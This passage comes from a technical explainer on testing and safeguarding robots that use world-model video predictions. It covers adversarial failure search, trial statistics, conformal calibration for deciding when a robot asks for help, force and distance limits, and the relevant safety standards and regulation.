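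For the robot tasks, the noise is a vector of 57,600 numbers. $C$ keeps the vector's length close to that of a random draw, about 240, as the rescaling by Hegde and colleagues did. It also penalises patterns that repeat across the image and correlations between the numbers, because noise of the right length can still contain visible structure. To save memory, StressDream approximates the gradient without working back through all the denoising steps.

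Seo and colleagues first checked the method on a simulated car whose steering randomly reversed 20% of the time. Because they knew the car's true behaviour, they could work out which of 5,000 drives might end in a forbidden zone. StressDream found most of the dangerous drives and raised few false alarms. Without $C$, it also predicted failure for many safe drives.

They then tested StressDream on recordings of 100 real failures from six robot tasks, using a version of Ctrl-World trained further on successes and failures. Ordinary sampling detected 54% of the failures and StressDream detected 94%. StressDream also predicted failure for some runs that had succeeded. A risky motion can succeed by luck, so it is hard to count these predictions as errors, and the false rejection rate on real tasks is uncertain.

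Seo and colleagues also used the results to train a policy. They tested 40 successful demonstrations per task and cut the weight to a tenth for any demonstration that StressDream could turn into a failure. The policy trained on these weighted demonstrations succeeded in 71% of real trials, compared with 39% when all demonstrations counted equally.

StressDream can only find outcomes that the world model has learned to generate. A driving model that had not trained on collisions could not produce one, and in one example the other car vanished. The tester also has to name the feared outcome in advance, and the search may raise the judge's score without meaningfully changing the video. Finding a spill also doesn't show how likely it is. A robot that refused every plan with a conceivable bad outcome would never serve any water, so the search is best used to choose which plans to try on hardware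 with a dummy in place of the guest. The search is also slow, taking about half an hour for 20 rounds on the driving model with one data-centre graphics processor.

### How many real trials are enough

Suppose the robot then serves 30 cups of water without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{30}$. The highest failure rate still compatible with it at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

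$$(1-p)^{30} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 9.5\%$$

So 30 perfect trials cannot rule out a failure in nearly one cup out of ten. For larger numbers, the limit is roughly $3/n$.

| To show that the failure rate is below | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

One failure in 30 trials raises the limit to about 15%. If only 15 of the trials use an ambiguous instruction, the limit for those instructions is 18% even if all 15 succeed. The trials must also resemble real use. Thirty attempts with the same cup in the same place show how reliably the robot repeats one motion, but they show little about how it handles other cups. A builder who changes the policy, the scorer or the number of candidates has to run the trials again.

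The tester should count spills, refusals and contact with people separately, because a rate that is acceptable for refusals may be far too high for contact. People who judge the trials should not know which version is running. 1X chose versions at random and hid their identity from the operators. It scored each session as

$$\frac{\text{successes} - 3\times\text{resets} + 0.3\times\text{attempts}}{\text{attempts}}$$

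so one human reset cancels three successes. The last term was meant to reward frequent attempts, but dividing by the number of attempts turns it into a constant 0.3. It is worth trying out a score on a few invented results before using it to choose a robot.

### When the robot should act, ask or learn

Even a well-tested robot will meet requests it does not understand or cannot carry out. The selection systems described earlier would pick a plan anyway. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy extended FOREWARN, which describes each predicted outcome in words, so the robot can also ask a question or request help. They published this method, uncertainty-aware policy steering, in February 2026.

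The policy proposes ten plans. A single action chunk is too short to show a clear outcome, so the world model predicts the chunk's result and the policy continues from the predicted image. The two alternate until each plan covers a whole stage of the task, such as grasping. A vision-language model then describes each plan's outcome. The system merges identical descriptions and adds the option "none of the above". A second vision-language model estimates the probability that each option is what the user wants.

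These probabilities tend to be overconfident. If all ten plans put a block in the right-hand hole, a model asked to choose will probably pick that hole, even when the instruction is to use the side of the user's dominant hand. To counter this, the system first asks what the user might mean:

$$P(y \mid \text{outcomes}, c) = \sum_{\theta} P(y \mid \text{outcomes}, \theta)\; P(\theta \mid c)$$

Here $c$ is the instruction, $\theta$ is a possible intention and $y$ is an option. Suppose a guest asks for the cup "the usual way", and the model assigns a 60% probability that the robot should hold the handle and a 40% probability that it should leave the handle free. If the robot holds the handle in every plan, that option gets a probability of about 0.6, and "none of the above" gets about 0.4 because no plan leaves the handle free.

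### How the threshold comes from labelled examples

Conformal prediction, the method used here, uses labelled examples to find how low the probability of a correct option tends to fall, and sets a threshold accordingly. It doesn't require the system to be well calibrated, which would mean that options it assigns an 80% probability are right about 80% of the time.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy collected 80 scenarios for each task, half with clear instructions and half with ambiguous ones, and labelled every acceptable option at each decision. The score of a scenario is

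$$\kappa = 1 - \min_{i}\;\min_{y \in Y_i^*} P(y \mid x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is what the model receives at decision $i$, and $Y_i^*$ is the set of correct options. If either of two bins would be acceptable and the model gives them 0.55 and 0.35, the score is 0.65. Taking the lowest probability over the whole task allows for the fact that later decisions depend on earlier ones.

They wanted the set to contain all correct options in at least 85% of scenarios. With 80 examples, the threshold $\hat q$ is the 69th lowest score, since $(80+1) \times 0.85 = 68.85$, which rounds up to 69. At run time, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least $1-\hat q$. If $\hat q$ is 0.68, it keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.32.

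| Options that pass the threshold | In the cup example | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| One plan | Hold the handle, 0.90 | Acts |
| Two or more options | Hold the handle, 0.50; leave it free, 0.42 | Asks which one the user means |
| Only "none of the above" | None, 0.85 | Asks a person to take control and demonstrate |

All the options may also fall below the threshold, for example when four options each have a probability of 0.25. The published rule does not cover this case, so a builder should make the robot stop.

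When a person takes control, the system records how their commands differ from the policy's. A small network learns these corrections, while the original policy stays unchanged. Afterwards, five of the ten proposals may include corrections and the other five do not, so the robot keeps its old skills. The researchers then calibrate again, because the new proposals change the distribution of scores.

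### What asking achieved

In one test, a real robot arm had to put a cup into one of two bins. Each method had 20 trials with clear instructions and 20 with ambiguous ones.

| | Success, clear | False acceptance, clear | Success, ambiguous | False acceptance, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 35% | – | 35% | – |
| FOREWARN | 80% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Calibrated, with questions | 85% | 5% | 65% | 10% |
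| The same, after learning | 90% | 10% | 80% | 20% |

Most of the gain came when instructions were ambiguous, and part of it reflects the extra information in users' answers. Calibration made less difference when instructions were clear. With clear instructions in a simulated task of putting a nut on a peg, FOREWARN succeeded in 65% of trials and the calibrated system in 60%, a difference of one trial.

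Learning raised success further but also changed how the robot failed. Before learning, it correctly asked for help in a quarter of the ambiguous trials. Afterwards, it never asked for help, and every remaining failure was a false acceptance. False acceptances rose from 10% to 20%. That is a difference of only two trials and could be chance, but the same increase is worth checking for when testing a retrained robot.

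The system also required less human work. For the cup task, people controlled the robot for 6% of the steps, with each question counted as one step. The figure was 10% when a person watched and intervened at will, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its policy disagreed. The copies can disagree about the exact motion even when all of them would put the cup in the right bin, so asking at every disagreement leads to unnecessary requests.

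### What the guarantee assumes

The 85% guarantee applies to the choice among descriptions. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy assume that the world model's predictions match what will happen and that the descriptions are complete and correct. If the world model wrongly shows a weak grip lifting the cup, the robot may choose the description of that outcome with high confidence and drop the cup.

The guarantee is also an average. Suppose the set contains all correct options in 95% of clear cases and 75% of ambiguous ones. With equal numbers of each, the average is 85%. If four out of five guests give ambiguous instructions, it falls to 79%, even though the robot hasn't changed. The true rate for a given threshold also depends on which examples happened to be collected, and with 80 scenarios it typically differs from 85% by about 4 points.

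The calculation assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. New cups, different lighting or a retrained policy can break this assumption, and so can an update to a commercial vision-language model that the builder doesn't control. The probabilities may still look normal, so the robot cannot detect the problem from them alone.

The builder therefore has to keep labelling a sample of cases during use. If the true rate is still 85%, 13 or more misses in 50 cases would occur only about 3% of the time. With that many misses, the robot should go back to asking before every action until the builder has collected new examples and reset the threshold.

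### Limits that do not depend on the prediction

Limits on speed, force and workspace must hold even if the generated future is completely wrong. A separate controller enforces them using measured joint positions, motor currents and distances, and the planner must not be able to change the limits.

A distance limit has to allow for the time it takes to stop. If a person may approach at speed $v_h$, the robot moves at $v_r$, the system reacts in time $t_r$ and the robot then brakes steadily for time $t_s$, the required distance is

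$$S = v_h\,(t_r + t_s) + v_r\,t_r + \tfrac12 v_r\,t_s$$

plus an allowance for sensor error. Safety engineers usually assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. With a robot speed of 0.5 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping time of 0.2 seconds, the distance is 58 centimetres. A robot that hands over a cup has to come closer than that, so for the last part of the motion it must rely on low speed and limited force.

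ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, covers both methods. Its 2025 edition incorporates the guidance on shared workspaces from an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066, and states more explicitly how reliable safety functions must be. ISO/TS 15066 limits a steady squeeze to 140 newtons on a hand and 65 on a face. Even 65 newtons is many times the force needed to hold a cup, so a fragile cup needs a separate limit on grip force. ISO 10218 does not cover household robots, and ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, but the same principles are useful for both industrial and personal care robots.

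A video judge is a poor safety function because it would be hard to show that it is reliable enough. A common requirement for robots, performance level d, requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. To show this by trials alone, a builder would need about 3 million hours without a failure, or more than 340 years of continuous running. Engineers instead use simple, redundant components with known failure rates, but no comparable figures exist for a neural network that scores videos.

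The EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires control systems with self-evolving behaviour to keep a machine within its defined task and movement space and to let people correct the machine at all times. Learning must not change safety settings in a way that could create a hazard. If a self-evolving machine-learning system performs a safety function, an outside body has to assess it. A frozen scorer that only chooses between grasps may avoid that requirement if separate limits keep people safe, but that argument would be harder to make for a system that learns from corrections and also decides when the arm must stop.

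Anyone who makes an unplanned software change can also become legally responsible as the manufacturer if the change creates a new hazard and requires new protective devices. A builder who plans to retrain robots on users' preferences should therefore include retraining in the original risk assessment.

The tester should check the limits by bypassing the planner and sending deliberately bad commands, such as a fast motion towards a dummy's face. Stopping has to be safe as well. A robot that opens its gripper when it stops would drop hot water on the guest, so the robot should hold the cup still until a person takes over.

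### Failures, signs, tests and responses

| Failure | Sign | Test | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot cannot follow the generated motion | Links bend, or joint speeds jump | Calculate joint positions for the whole path | Reject the video and try another |
| The hand stops short of the cup | Misses in the same direction | Measure the distance from fingers to handle | Use stereo cameras and correct the approach |
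| The world model falsely predicts success | Results are worse than predicted | Predict the results of verified failing plans | Add failure data and use fewer candidates |
| Sampling misses a rare spill | Good average, occasional accident | Search the starting noise, then use props | Prefer a plan for which the search finds no spill |
| The scorer prefers the wrong outcome | A clean picture beats the right grasp | Score labelled pairs that differ in one respect | Correct the labels and retrain the scorer |
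| The instruction is ambiguous | Several options pass the threshold | Include vague instructions in the trials | Ask the user |
| No proposed plan is acceptable | Only "none of the above" passes | Offer only bad outcomes | Stop and ask for a demonstration |
| The scene changes during the motion | The camera image differs from the prediction | Move the cup while the arm is moving | Cancel the plan and use a new image |
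| Calibration is out of date | Too many misses in recent labelled cases | Keep labelling a sample during use | Ask before acting, then recalibrate |
| The arm comes too close or presses too hard | A distance or force limit trips | Send bad commands with a dummy in place | Stop, keep hold of the cup and call a person |
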